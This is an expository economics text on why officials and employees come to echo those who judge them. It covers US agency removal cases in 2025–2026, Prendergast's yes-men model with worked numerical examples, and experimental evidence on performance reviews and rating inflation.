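Regulators shielded from voters may come to depend on the industry they regulate. Alesina and Tabellini recommend bureaucrats when vested interests have large stakes, but the bureaucrat in their model is motivated by future job offers, and many of a regulator's offers come from the firms under regulation. The regulator may therefore want to impress the firms the agency is supposed to restrain. The higher electricity prices in states with appointed regulators are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Before recommending insulation for a post, it would be useful to know who usually hires the people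 who leave it.

### Protection that politicians can withdraw

Politicians can repeal, reinterpret or ignore the laws that protect officials. The Second Bank of the United States, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, five appointed by the president and the rest chosen by private stockholders. President Andrew Jackson, who called the bank a "hydra of corruption", could not control it, but in 1832 he vetoed the extension of its charter. He then won re-election easily, and that ended the bank. It had depended on voters' approval even though its directors did not. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the bank's independence proved its downfall.

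That ruling came out of a dispute over the present central bank, the Federal Reserve, whose governors the president can remove only "for cause". In August 2025 President Donald Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook, the first such attempt in the Fed's 111 years. He accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Cook denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, notes that replacing Cook could give Trump's appointees a majority on the board.

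On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave Cook in office while the case continues. The Court reasoned that if the president alone could decide what counts as cause, he could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would have this in mind when they voted. This reasoning matches the theory of career concerns. A threat of removal can affect votes without being carried out, and the votes would not reveal whether it had affected them. The Fed kept its main interest rate unchanged in the first half of 2026 despite Trump's demands for cuts, so any effect was too small to give him the cuts he wanted.

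The Court decided only that Cook was owed notice and a chance to respond, and it said that Trump could try again. In the fall the White House set up a committee to consider the allegations. Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, an agency head he appointed and his choice for labor secretary. Whatever the merits of the allegations, all three have reason to want the president's approval. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook declined in November to attend a hearing planned for December, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. In early December Cook was still a governor, and no court had finally decided whether there was cause to remove her.

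Other agencies lost their protection on the same day. Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A 1914 law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The reasoning extends to agencies that deal with labor relations and product safety, among others, but the Court did not apply it to the Federal Reserve.

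The Supreme Court based its ruling on the Constitution, but it also argued that officials who use the president's power should answer to the president so that voters can hold one person responsible. It added that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. If so, insulation merely changes whose approval counts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that the decision could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression". The models support a point on each side. Making commissioners removable makes it easier to correct those who want the wrong things, but it also gives commissioners more reason to go along with a president who wants the wrong things.

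The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US employment figures, shows how much can depend on staff below the head of an agency. In August 2025 it reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, as NTD's *Trump Names Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Bureau of Labor Statistics* recounts. Without offering evidence, Trump accused the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the numbers, and he dismissed her in the second year of her four-year term. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the commissioner has no part in producing these estimates and sees them only shortly before publication. Later revisions lowered average job growth for 2025 from about 50,000 a month to 15,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number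 revised down by over a million for 2025*.

So far McEntarfer's dismissal does not seem to have distorted the figures. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence of manipulation since then, and the bureau has continued to publish bad news. It released the largest downward revisions since those that led to her dismissal. Hours later, on August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, as the new commissioner. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would have to approve any change to data or methods.

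The staff themselves are less secure than they were. The bureau lost many experienced people in 2025, and more than a third of its senior posts were thought to be vacant at the start of 2026. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, most of whom work on policy. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, fears these will include the statisticians.

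## Why do employees echo their supervisor's opinion?

Most employees depend on a supervisor's approval, even in firms that measure output closely. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reports that Lincoln Electric, a US manufacturer well known for paying by the piece, has based about half of workers' pay on the supervisor's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Economists call this subjective performance evaluation, which means that rewards depend on a superior's opinion of the work rather than on a measure others can check. It can turn employees into yes-men even if they don't enjoy flattering and their supervisor doesn't enjoy being flattered.

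### Paid for agreement

The standard explanation comes from *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993). A firm wants to know a number, such as the best price for a new product, and hires a worker to investigate. More effort gives the worker a more accurate finding, but the firm can't observe effort and never learns the true number. It can only check the report against the supervisor's own rough estimate. Because the worker and the supervisor are estimating the same number, a careful finding will usually be closer to the supervisor's estimate than a careless one. The firm can therefore motivate effort by paying the worker more when the report agrees with the supervisor.

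The trouble starts when the worker picks up a hint of the supervisor's view, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. Suppose the worker's finding is 10, with an error variance of 1. The supervisor's view has an error variance of 4, and nobody has any other information about X. The worker's hint of that view is 16, with a further variance of 5. Pay falls with the square of the gap between the report and the supervisor's view, so the best-paid report is the worker's best guess at that view. (In Prendergast's model the worker earns a reward for coming close enough, as de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) explain in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*. With these numbers that would lead to the same report.)

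The finding suggests that the supervisor's view is near 10, with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, since both contain errors. The hint suggests 16, also with a variance of 5. The two clues are equally reliable, so the best guess is halfway between them:

(10 + 16) / 2 = 13

An honest report of the finding would be 10. Because the supervisor's view is some evidence about X, a worker who wanted only to estimate X would also move toward the hint, but just to 10.6. The supervisor already has that view and needs only the finding from the worker.

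A rational supervisor expects the worker to lean and corrects for it. Suppose the supervisor's view is really 14, so the hint was 2 too high. The supervisor knows that the report is the average of the finding and the hint, but doesn't know what the hint was. Using the view in its place gives an estimate of the finding:

2 × 13 − 14 = 12

This estimate is 2 too high because the hint was 2 too high. These errors cancel out over many reports, so the supervisor isn't biased. But each estimate now contains the hint's error as well as the worker's, so its variance is 1 + 5 = 6 instead of 1. The firm hired someone whose analysis was more accurate than the supervisor's own view, but it ends up with less accurate information.

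When the supervisor combines this information with their own view, the error variance falls from 4 to 2.4. With an honest report it would have fallen to 0.8. Oddly, a supervisor who took the 13 at face value would arrive at the same estimate of X, 13.2, but would believe that its error variance was only 0.8. In this example, failing to correct leads to overconfidence. (A later section describes a ruler whose failure to correct did far more harm.)

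It doesn't help to correct the report first and then pay for agreement between the corrected figure and the supervisor's view. The correction only doubles every gap, so the report of 13 still earns the most.

In the table, the finding is always 10 and the hint is always 16, but the hint's accuracy varies. The last column shows how much the worker earns from a slightly more accurate finding, compared with a worker who has no hint.

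| Variance of the hint | Best-paid report | Variance of the finding after correction | Reward for better analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 11.2 | 2.25 | 64% |
| 5 | 13 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | 15 | 26 | 3% |
| 0 | 16 | No information left | 0% |

A worker who knows the supervisor's view exactly can repeat it without doing any analysis. When the worker's hint about that view has a variance of 5, a small improvement in its accuracy earns the worker as much as an equal improvement in the finding. Time spent studying the supervisor is an influence activity, meaning effort to improve the evaluator's opinion of the worker instead of serving the organization's goals. Here that time is wasted, and the better hint also makes the report less informative.

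Gibbons, drawing on work by George Baker, explains that a good performance measure leads people to do valuable things, and that a high correlation with what the firm wants is not enough. So the fact that a supervisor's view tracks the truth does not by itself justify paying employees to agree with it.

### Lower incentives and fewer questions

Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. A worker on a flat salary has no reason to shift his report toward the supervisor's opinion, but he also has less reason to work hard. Suppose his lower effort raises the variance of his finding from 1 to 3. That is still better than the variance of 6 the supervisor gets from a harder-working yes-man, and the firm saves the bonus. If the unmotivated worker's finding had a variance of 10, the yes-man would be the better choice.

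A compromise is possible if workers dislike misreporting. Suppose the worker dislikes departing from the finding as much as departing from the supervisor's view. The best report is then 11.5, and the corrected finding has a variance of 1.56. If weaker incentives also made the analysis less careful and raised its variance to 2, the supervisor would end up with a variance of 2.7, still less than half of 6.

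The other result is that decisions become more centralized. In the example, consulting an honest worker cuts the supervisor's error variance by 3.2, and consulting a yes-man cuts it by 1.6. If a report costs the firm as much as 2 units of error variance, the supervisor should consult an honest worker but decide alone if only a yes-man is available.

Boot, Milbourn and Thakor (2002), in *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting*, reach a similar conclusion about investment projects. The title compares managers who follow their boss's views to sunflowers turning toward the sun. In their model, a vice president sends a project to an analyst, who wants to look talented and so tends to confirm what the vice president already thinks. They suggest that executives decide for themselves on projects they have a strong opinion about, for or against, and delegate the others. This is good advice if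 the strong opinions are well founded, but an overconfident executive who followed it would stop seeking second opinions on the projects where they could help most.

### Why don't supervisors keep their opinions to themselves?

The simplest remedy in Prendergast's model is for supervisors to hide their views until the report is in. But the economist Robin Hanson points out in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests this is because most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them in the same way. A manager whose subordinates all disagree with them looks incompetent, so the manager has a reason to let subordinates know what to think while appearing to welcome dissent. Bosses may also want to show dominance. Hanson gives no data for these conjectures.

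A less cynical reason for managers to share what they know is that it saves workers from discovering it again. In De Bettignies and Zabojnik's model, workers have no motive to flatter, because their reward depends on whether the manager's final estimate is close to the truth. But a worker who learns what the manager knows may still work less, because further effort adds less to the estimate. The manager should therefore share the information if it makes the worker's task much easier, but may prefer to hide it if it helps only a little.

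Because managers sometimes hide information, a worker whose manager claims to know nothing will suspect that the manager is hiding something and put in somewhat less effort, even when the claim is true. De Bettignies and Zabojnik find that managers would share more often if they could commit to a policy in advance. Their example is "open book" management, in which firms show employees detailed financial records.

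Supervisors can also try to undo agreement once it has formed. Boot and colleagues quote Alfred P. Sloan Jr., the long-time head of General Motors, who found a meeting in complete agreement and proposed to postpone the matter "to give ourselves time to develop disagreement". Postponing helps only if participants expect no penalty for disagreeing at the next meeting.

### Can a contract buy both effort and honesty?

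Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm can get both effort and honesty from a worker, without trading one against the other, by using a well-designed "integrity contract." The firm then reaches the first best, the outcome it could get if it could observe the worker's effort and finding directly.

A simple contract shows how this is possible in the example. The worker reports both the finding and a guess at the supervisor's view, and pay depends only on how close the guess is. The worker guesses 13, for the same reason as before, but gains nothing by changing the finding and so can report 10. The worker still has a reason to do the analysis carefully, because a more accurate finding leads to a better guess, but that reason is only a quarter as strong as it would be without the hint, as the table showed. The firm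 can make up for this by making pay four times as sensitive to errors in the guess and raising the base salary to keep average pay the same. The supervisor then receives a finding with a variance of 1.

This contract gives the worker no reason either to lie about the finding or to report it truthfully, so a slight wish to please the supervisor would be enough to make the worker report 13 instead of 10. No payment based only on the supervisor's view can solve this, because a worker with a finding of 12 and a hint of 14 would also guess 13, with the same confidence. If pay were all they cared about, the two workers would always choose the same report.

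The firm can tell these workers apart if a colleague studies X independently. The worker who found 10 expects the colleague to find about 10.6, while the worker who found 12 expects 12.2. The firm can pay each worker for predicting both the colleague's finding and the supervisor's view, and then calculate the worker's own finding from the two predictions. This works only if the colleague is honest and the worker has no hint of what the colleague found.

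To choose the right rate of pay, the firm also has to know how accurate the hint is and how much the worker dislikes effort. If the worker knows the supervisor's view exactly, the contract gives no reason to work, whatever the rate of pay. Glover notes in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* that even simple models of this kind can produce complicated contracts, and Gibbons adds that the best contract in the classic model of incentive pay is extremely sensitive to such details.

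The contract works best if the hint reaches the worker by chance. If workers can improve the hint by studying the supervisor, paying four times as much for a good guess also quadruples the reward for doing so. Workers would then report honestly but spend too much time on office politics.

The hardest requirement is commitment. A supervisor who believes the answer is 14 may doubt the ability of a worker who reports 10. The contract keeps that doubt from affecting this year's pay, but the worker will still lean toward 14 if it might affect a later promotion. Similarly, Boot and colleagues argue that paying every analyst the same regardless of reputation would remove the motive to echo the boss, but that the firm could not keep to this policy for long. Analysts with good reputations would leave for better pay elsewhere, and the firm would want to dismiss the others or cut their wages.

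The firm must also be honest about the supervisor's view, since it could save money by claiming that the worker's guess was far off. A court can't check what the supervisor thought. According to Gibbons, agreements based on such judgements last only if both sides value their reputations more than what they could gain by cheating. Ewerhart and Schmitz refute the claim that incentive pay must distort what workers report. But their result is a much less reliable guide for a firm in which the same supervisor gives out the bonus, recommends promotions and is the only source for what he or she believed.

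### Rivals for promotion

Employees who are competing for promotion can become yes-men even if they get no bonus for agreeing. In Nyman and Cummins (2007), *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, employees gather private information and use it to make investment decisions. They agree too much with their supervisor if the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives.

Suppose a supervisor favours investment A. An employee has evidence that B is better with probability 0.6, and expects a rival to choose A. If the results arrive before the promotion, whoever was right wins. If they don't, the supervisor promotes the one who chose A. By choosing A as well, the employee has an even chance. By choosing B, the employee wins only if the results arrive and B was better. With a probability q that the results arrive in time, choosing B is worthwhile if

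0.6 × q > 0.5

so q must be above 83 percent.

Nyman and Cummins list a larger pay rise for the winner among the possible remedies, which seems to contradict Prendergast's case for weaker incentives. A larger prize wouldn't change the comparison above, because it makes winning more valuable whichever investment the employee chooses. It would, however, give employees a reason to gather better evidence. An employee who was 90 percent sure of B would find it worthwhile to choose B whenever q was above 56 percent. But in Prendergast's model, the pay itself creates the motive to lean toward the supervisor's opinion.

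Nyman and Cummins also suggest running contests among employees who handle similar tasks, so that a dissenter can expect a rival to have seen much the same evidence. The firm can also let a committee choose the winner, which reduces the influence of any one supervisor's prior opinion, or drop the contest and give each employee an individual contract.

Ambition can also lead employees to disagree. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu consider people who alone know how accurate their information is. People with accurate information have more reason to disobey an instruction, so disobeying can make a person look able. Someone with less accurate information may then disobey to look able too. One reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias described workplaces where employees disagreed with management to look clever, and thought this was more common in engineering. The anecdote fits the theory,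 since engineers often know things their managers cannot check.

### Watching the work and waiting for results

Another reader of Overcoming Bias objected to Prendergast's model on the grounds that a boss who understands the work can judge it in other ways, such as by looking at how hard employees are trying, which factors they consider and what approaches others are taking. The firm could then reward careful methods whatever the conclusion. But supervisors often delegate a question because they lack the time or expertise to study it themselves. They may see that an employee worked late without knowing whether the employee spent the evening on the analysis or on finding out what the supervisor wanted to hear. For cases where employees know much more than the boss, the same reader suggested prizes or prediction markets, which reward people once the outcome is known.

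Hanson replied that the basic problem remains even if the boss has other clues. The example supports this, but also shows how much other clues can help. Suppose a later result measures X with an error variance of 20, making it far less accurate than the supervisor's view. If pay depends only on how close the report comes to this result, the worker reports 10.6, the best estimate of X. The result's error makes pay less predictable but doesn't distort the report, because the worker can't predict that error. If half of the pay depends on the result and half on the supervisor's view, the worker reports 11.8, which is closer to the best estimate than 13 but still skewed toward the supervisor's view.

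Waiting for results works less well if only some decisions produce them. In the model by Boot and colleagues, the vice president sees how accepted projects turn out but never learns what a rejected project would have earned. Suppose the vice president gives a project a 30 percent chance of success, half of analysts are talented and always judge projects correctly, and the other half are right 70 percent of the time. An analyst's pay in each of two periods depends on how likely the vice president thinks it is that the analyst is talented.

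If all analysts report honestly, one who recommends rejecting a project has an estimated 55 percent chance of being talented, in both periods. For one who recommends accepting it, the estimate is 42 percent in the first period and rises to 59 percent in the second if the project succeeds. Two periods at 55 percent are worth more to an analyst than one at 42 and one at 59, so even an analyst who is certain that the project will succeed does better by recommending rejection.

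*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Block, 2001) objects more broadly that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where no market punishes bad decisions. Competition should weed out firms whose managers just enjoy flattery. But the firm in Prendergast's model already chooses the most profitable pay scheme, and it still has yes-men. Its competitors face the same problem, and none gains an advantage until it finds a better way to check employees' work.

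Employees can also benefit from agreeing with a supervisor on matters unrelated to the quality of their work. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which three workers performed a task and a manager chose which of them would be paid more. The manager could see both their performance and their opinions on questions of artistic taste and public policy. When workers could change their stated opinions after learning the manager's, most of them did. They conformed less when chance decided the payments, so most of this behaviour was strategic. Workers who performed worse conformed more.

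Most managers rewarded good performance, but a significant share also favoured workers who agreed with them. They did so less when they knew that workers could have changed their opinions, as a rational supervisor would. Prendergast's theory can't explain why they rewarded agreement at all, since an opinion about art is no evidence of how well someone did the task. These managers seem to have liked people who thought as they did. (Evidence from reviews in real workplaces comes next.)

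Robin and colleagues also tested some remedies. Workers conformed less when changing an opinion cost them money. Managers paid more attention to performance when it was measured less noisily, and slightly more still when their own pay depended on the workers' output. Neither change stopped managers from rewarding agreement, and workers flattered managers just as much when the managers' pay was at stake.

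## What do performance reviews reward in practice?

An annual performance review covers a whole year's work, and employees can try to improve it in many ways. De Janvry, He and colleagues explain in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2023) that in 1988 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts divided these influence activities into two kinds. The productive kind is real work that employees choose because the evaluator will notice it. The nonproductive kind, such as picking up the evaluator's children from school, does nothing for the organization.

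Supervisors can distort reviews too. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) analyses what happens when supervisors act on their personal preferences among employees at the expense of performance. Good work then earns less than it should, and some people end up in the wrong jobs.

### Why firms limit what a review can do

Suppose an employee earns a bonus of b for each rating point. A unit of work and a unit of flattery each add one point, but only the work has any value to the firm, namely 1. If e units of work cost the employee e²/2 and u units of flattery cost u²/2, the employee supplies b units of each. The firm's salary offer has to make up for both costs, so the gain from the whole arrangement is

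b − b²/2 − b²/2 = b − b²

If flattery were impossible, the best bonus would be 1. When flattery is possible, that bonus leaves no gain, because the loss from flattery cancels out what the work adds. The best bonus is then 0.5, which leaves a gain of 0.25.

Favouritism is a second reason to keep bonuses small. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, use a version of Prendergast and Topel's model in which a supervisor who cares about an employee adds points to an honest rating:

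extra points = (care for the employee × value of a point to the employee) / cost of being inaccurate

The firm can't see how much each supervisor cares about their employees, so it can't tell a good employee from a well-liked one. If every supervisor cared equally, the firm could subtract the extra points this adds to ratings. Halving the bonus halves those extra points.

Firms can also take the decision away from supervisors. Prendergast and Topel argue that this is why firms allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, even knowing the rules will sometimes give a bad result, and why they may attach pay to jobs. Promotion by seniority is one such rule. Flattery can't change when someone joined the firm, but the longest-serving candidate may not be the best one. Firms could instead check supervisors' decisions directly, but Prendergast and Topel warn that this can create yes-men.

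### Two supervisors, one evaluator

China's "3+1 Supports" programme hires more than 30,000 graduates a year for two-year posts in rural townships, where they work as clerks, primary-school teachers or nurses. Most want the permanent post that can follow, and they need a satisfactory review to get it. Each graduate has two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, who both assign work. Only one writes the review that counts, and the graduate normally knows which.

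De Janvry and colleagues worked with two provincial governments to vary whether employees knew who would evaluate them. The experiment covered all 3,785 graduates whom the provinces employed in September 2017. A random draw decided which of two supervisors would evaluate each graduate. The researchers told two-thirds of the graduates at the start who it was. They told the rest only that it could be either supervisor and that they would find out at the end of the evaluation cycle. They did not tell the supervisors in either group who the evaluator was. The following June, they collected ratings from both supervisors and from up to five colleagues, whose opinions had no effect on the graduate's career.

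Since the choice was random, the two supervisors should have given the same ratings on average unless the graduate treated them differently.

| Effect of making one supervisor the evaluator instead of the other | Graduate knew | Graduate did not know |
|---|---|---|
| That supervisor's rating minus the other's (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.31 | −0.10 |
| Share of the graduate's tasks that came from that supervisor | +3.1 points | −1.5 points |
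| Chance that the graduate's most important task came from that supervisor | +7.2 points | −1.5 points |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The swing of 0.31 in the first row means a known evaluator rated the graduate about 0.16 points higher than the other supervisor did. Graduates also improved more in the areas that a known evaluator considered important.

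Graduates reported the figures on tasks themselves. Supervisors' accounts of the work they had assigned showed no such difference, so graduates were probably paying more attention to the evaluator's tasks, not receiving more of them. The gap also does not seem to come from evaluators becoming kinder once they discovered their role. About two-thirds of the supervisors in the first group did not know their role until they had finished their ratings, and the gap was almost the same whether they knew or not.

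Hiding the evaluator's identity improved the graduates' work. Colleagues' ratings rose by 0.22 points, about the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Ratings from the supervisor who was not the evaluator also rose by 0.22 points, while the evaluator's own rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05. Monthly pay, which in some posts includes a bonus for things like attendance and overtime, rose by 49 yuan, or 2.3 percent. Nurses earned 116 yuan more, the equivalent of nearly six extra night shifts a month, but there were only 193 of them and the estimate is imprecise.

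These results fit the reasoning behind the experiment. If either supervisor might be the evaluator, an hour spent pleasing one of them has only an even chance of counting, but work that both can see will count either way.

About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed posts, but hiding who the evaluator was did not make dropping out more common. The colleagues also seem to have been generous judges, since on average 71 percent of them placed the graduate in the top tenth of the organization.

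Hiding the evaluator's identity also removes only the reason to please one supervisor more than the other. If both supervisors want to hear that a policy is working, the graduate has as much reason as before to tell them so. De Janvry and colleagues note that the method may not help if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organization can tell which one.

### Does flattery work?

The Chinese experiment provides better evidence of productive influence than of flattery, which employees tend to hide. About 15 percent of graduates named their personal relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job. Hiding the evaluator's identity lowered this share by 3 percentage points but did not change the share who named their relationships with colleagues.

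Evaluators from the graduate's home county also gave ratings 0.19 points higher than other evaluators, but only when the graduate knew who the evaluator was. If these evaluators had simply preferred people from home, the difference should have appeared in both groups. Graduates seem to have needed to make use of the connection. De Janvry and colleagues treat all this as suggestive because they never observed flattery itself.

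A correlation between how often employees say in a survey that they flatter their supervisors and how well they are rated would not show whether flattery improves ratings. Employees with good ratings may like their supervisors more and tell them so, and people with good social skills may be better at both flattery and the job. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

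The same difficulty affects a study of Nigeria's civil service by Rasul and Rogger, which de Janvry and colleagues cite. Organizations that made more use of incentives and monitoring completed fewer public projects, especially where officials were experienced. Experienced officials may have learned how to influence the people who judge them, but managers may also monitor more closely where projects are already going badly.

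Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. In the experiment by Robin and colleagues described in the previous section, some managers paid more to workers who agreed with them about art, so flattery can work even between strangers. Favouritism can also arise without flattery. *Multi-rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2024) cites an experiment by Angelovski and colleagues in which supervisors tended to favour people they had hired themselves.

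### Why most ratings are good

*Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers* (Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel, 2017) examined personnel records from two American and four European firms. Typically, more than 95 percent of ratings fell into three grades towards the top of the scale. One American service firm had inflated ratings, with 82 percent of managers' ratings in the top two of five grades and less than 1 percent in the bottom two. At the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker, 81 percent of white-collar ratings were in the middle grade. Such compression hides differences between employees even when the average rating is about right.

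Ratings are more generous when money depends on them. A meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams, which Kusterer and Sliwka cite, found that ratings used for raises and promotions were higher than those collected for research or feedback. But firms that link pay to ratings may differ from others in many ways, so Kusterer and Sliwka tested the effect in an online experiment.

In the experiment, 780 workers each typed the text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Each worker had a supervisor, who saw the results for one page or four and then rated the worker by estimating what percentage of the 100 images they had typed correctly. In some versions the worker received 2 cents for every percentage point in the rating, and in some the supervisor lost money for inaccurate ratings. Workers actually typed an average of between 42 and 43 percent of the images correctly in every version.

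| Pages seen | Rating set worker's bonus | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Average rating | Variation in performance that ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | No | 43.2 | 18% |
| One | Yes | No | 51.5 | 7.5% |
| One | No | Yes | 42.6 | 12% |
| One | Yes | Yes | 46.7 | 13% |
| Four | Yes | No | 50.4 | 17% |
| Four | Yes | Yes | 45.6 | 26% |

When workers had no bonus at stake, supervisors' ratings were right on average. When the rating set the worker's pay, supervisors inflated it by about 8 points, and the ratings explained less than half as much of the variation in performance. Paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two-thirds of this inflation, even though rating a worker 10 points above their best estimate cost the supervisor only 4 cents on average and gave the worker 20 cents. Accuracy pay did not make ratings more informative when workers had no bonus at stake.

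In an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, kinder supervisors were not noticeably more lenient than others when ratings determined bonuses, although the pair had expected the kindest to inflate ratings the most. The researchers measured kindness by asking supervisors to divide money between themselves and another worker. The kinder supervisors spent more time on their ratings, explained them at greater length and made smaller errors. Everyone was anonymous, so the experiment could not test how supervisors rate particular employees they are fond of.

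These supervisors were giving away the researchers' money, but *Lies and Biased Evaluation* (Rosaz and Villeval, 2011) put supervisors' own earnings at stake. In each of 221 pairs, a worker counted letters in paragraphs of text for ten minutes, and a supervisor marked the work and reported the score, which nobody checked. Scores fell into five bands, and up to the middle band, a higher report paid both of them more. Reporting the next band up gave the worker 5 more points but the supervisor 14 fewer, so a selfish supervisor would always report the middle band.

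Of the supervisors, 77 (35 percent) reported the wrong band. When the true score was outside the middle band, honesty cost the supervisor money, and 71 of 130 supervisors misreported the score. Among the 77 false reports, 41 raised both people's earnings, 29 raised the supervisor's at the worker's expense, and only 4 helped the worker at the supervisor's expense. When the true score was in the second-highest band, 44 percent of supervisors marked the worker down to the middle, but 40 percent told the truth at their own expense.

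Being generous was expensive in this experiment, so it is not surprising that few supervisors were. Together, the two experiments suggest that supervisors readily inflate ratings when someone else pays for it. As Ockenfels and colleagues note, most evaluators do not pay bonuses out of their own pockets.

### Do ratings predict careers?

In all six firms that Frederiksen and colleagues studied, employees with higher ratings earned more, won promotion more often and were less likely to leave. A rating one point higher was associated with 1.2 to 3.7 times the odds of promotion. The correlation between ratings and total pay in the same year was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. In the two firms that recorded why people left, low ratings were more closely related to dismissals than to resignations. Ratings also tended to persist, with a year-to-year correlation typically above 0.6.

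Firms use ratings to decide pay and promotions, so even arbitrary ratings would predict careers, and the link between the two does not show that supervisors can recognize good employees. In the Chinese experiment, two supervisors saw each graduate's work, but the government acted on the opinion of only one, the evaluator. An extra point from the evaluator was associated with a chance of a permanent post about 7 percentage points higher, while an extra point from the other supervisor made no detectable difference. This was true even when the graduate did not know which supervisor was the evaluator and had no reason to treat them differently.

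Persistent ratings are ambiguous too, since they may reflect an employee's steady performance or a supervisor's fixed opinion. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) found that supervisors in a Scandinavian service firm gave widely different ratings to subordinates of similar quality, so an employee's record depends partly on who wrote it. Some of the high ratings may be deserved, however. A draft of the same research reports that high-rating supervisors' teams did better on objective measures and that their employees were better paid.

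Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment is better evidence that ratings contain information, because the researchers knew each worker's true score and nobody's career depended on the rating. When supervisors had seen one page and had no bonus to give, their ratings explained 18 percent of the variation in true scores, a correlation of about 0.42. Real supervisors see more of an employee's work, but much of it is harder to judge than typing.

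### Hidden evaluators, several raters and pay for accuracy

In a 2011 survey of large US companies with formal reviews, 54 percent had a group process for settling ratings. Ockenfels and colleagues tested in a laboratory experiment whether groups rate more accurately than individuals. Workers counted the sevens in blocks of digits, and supervisors saw the number of blocks each worker solved correctly, with a random error added. Supervisors earned more for accurate ratings. In the second half of the experiment, the ratings also set the workers' pay.

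In that half, workers solved eight or nine blocks, and a supervisor who saw one such figure was wrong by 2.4 blocks on average. Three supervisors who saw one figure each, discussed the worker and had to agree on a rating were wrong by 1.8. A single supervisor who saw three figures was wrong by only 1.5, so the improvement came from the extra information, not the discussion. More accurate ratings may also have encouraged effort. In the last two rounds, after adjusting for earlier performance, workers with three supervisors solved about one block more than those whose single supervisor saw one figure, though the evidence is weak.

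These supervisors didn't know the workers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a group would restrain favouritism. In one company, Demeré and colleagues found that review committees were associated with less inflation of ratings but, surprisingly, more compression. Grabner and colleagues found that supervisors who inflated ratings received lower ratings themselves, which gives them a reason to be stricter. A committee is unlikely to add much information if only one member has seen the employee's work and the rest rely on that person's account.

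Paying for accuracy had a large effect in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, but it required a true score to compare each rating with. Firms without one could instead reward supervisors whose ratings match those of a committee or a senior manager. Supervisors would then have the same problem as the workers in Prendergast's model, because they would earn the most by guessing what somebody else thinks.

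Hiding the evaluator costs almost nothing and doesn't require a true score, but it does need at least two supervisors who know the employee's work about equally well. Another advantage is that it was tested on people whose careers depended on the outcome, while participants in the other two experiments worked for small sums and would not go on working for their supervisors.

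## Why do rulers and chief executives hear so little bad news?

Plutarch, who wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, thought that people welcome flatterers because they already flatter themselves. In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli advised a prince to guard against flattery by choosing a few wise advisers and letting only them speak freely, and only on matters he raises. He should question them closely, show anger if one holds back, and then decide alone. Machiavelli thought this wouldn't work for a prince who isn't wise himself, because he can't tell good advice from bad and each adviser will pursue his own interests.

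Economists have since found that advice can fail even if the ruler is sensible and the adviser wants exactly what the ruler wants.

### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but isn't soft on communism. Suppose better relations are as likely to be right as wrong, and the analyst's information is correct 90 percent of the time. Half of analysts share the president's aims. The other half are biased and recommend better relations whatever they know. Everyone later learns which policy was right. If honest analysts report what they find, the president will estimate the chance that an analyst is honest as follows:

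| Recommendation | It was right | It was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better relations | 47% | 9% |
| No change | 100% | 100% |

An analyst looks slightly less honest than before after correctly recommending better relations, but perfectly honest after wrongly opposing them. Feedback doesn't remove that penalty here, though it can stop pandering in Maskin and Tirole's election model.

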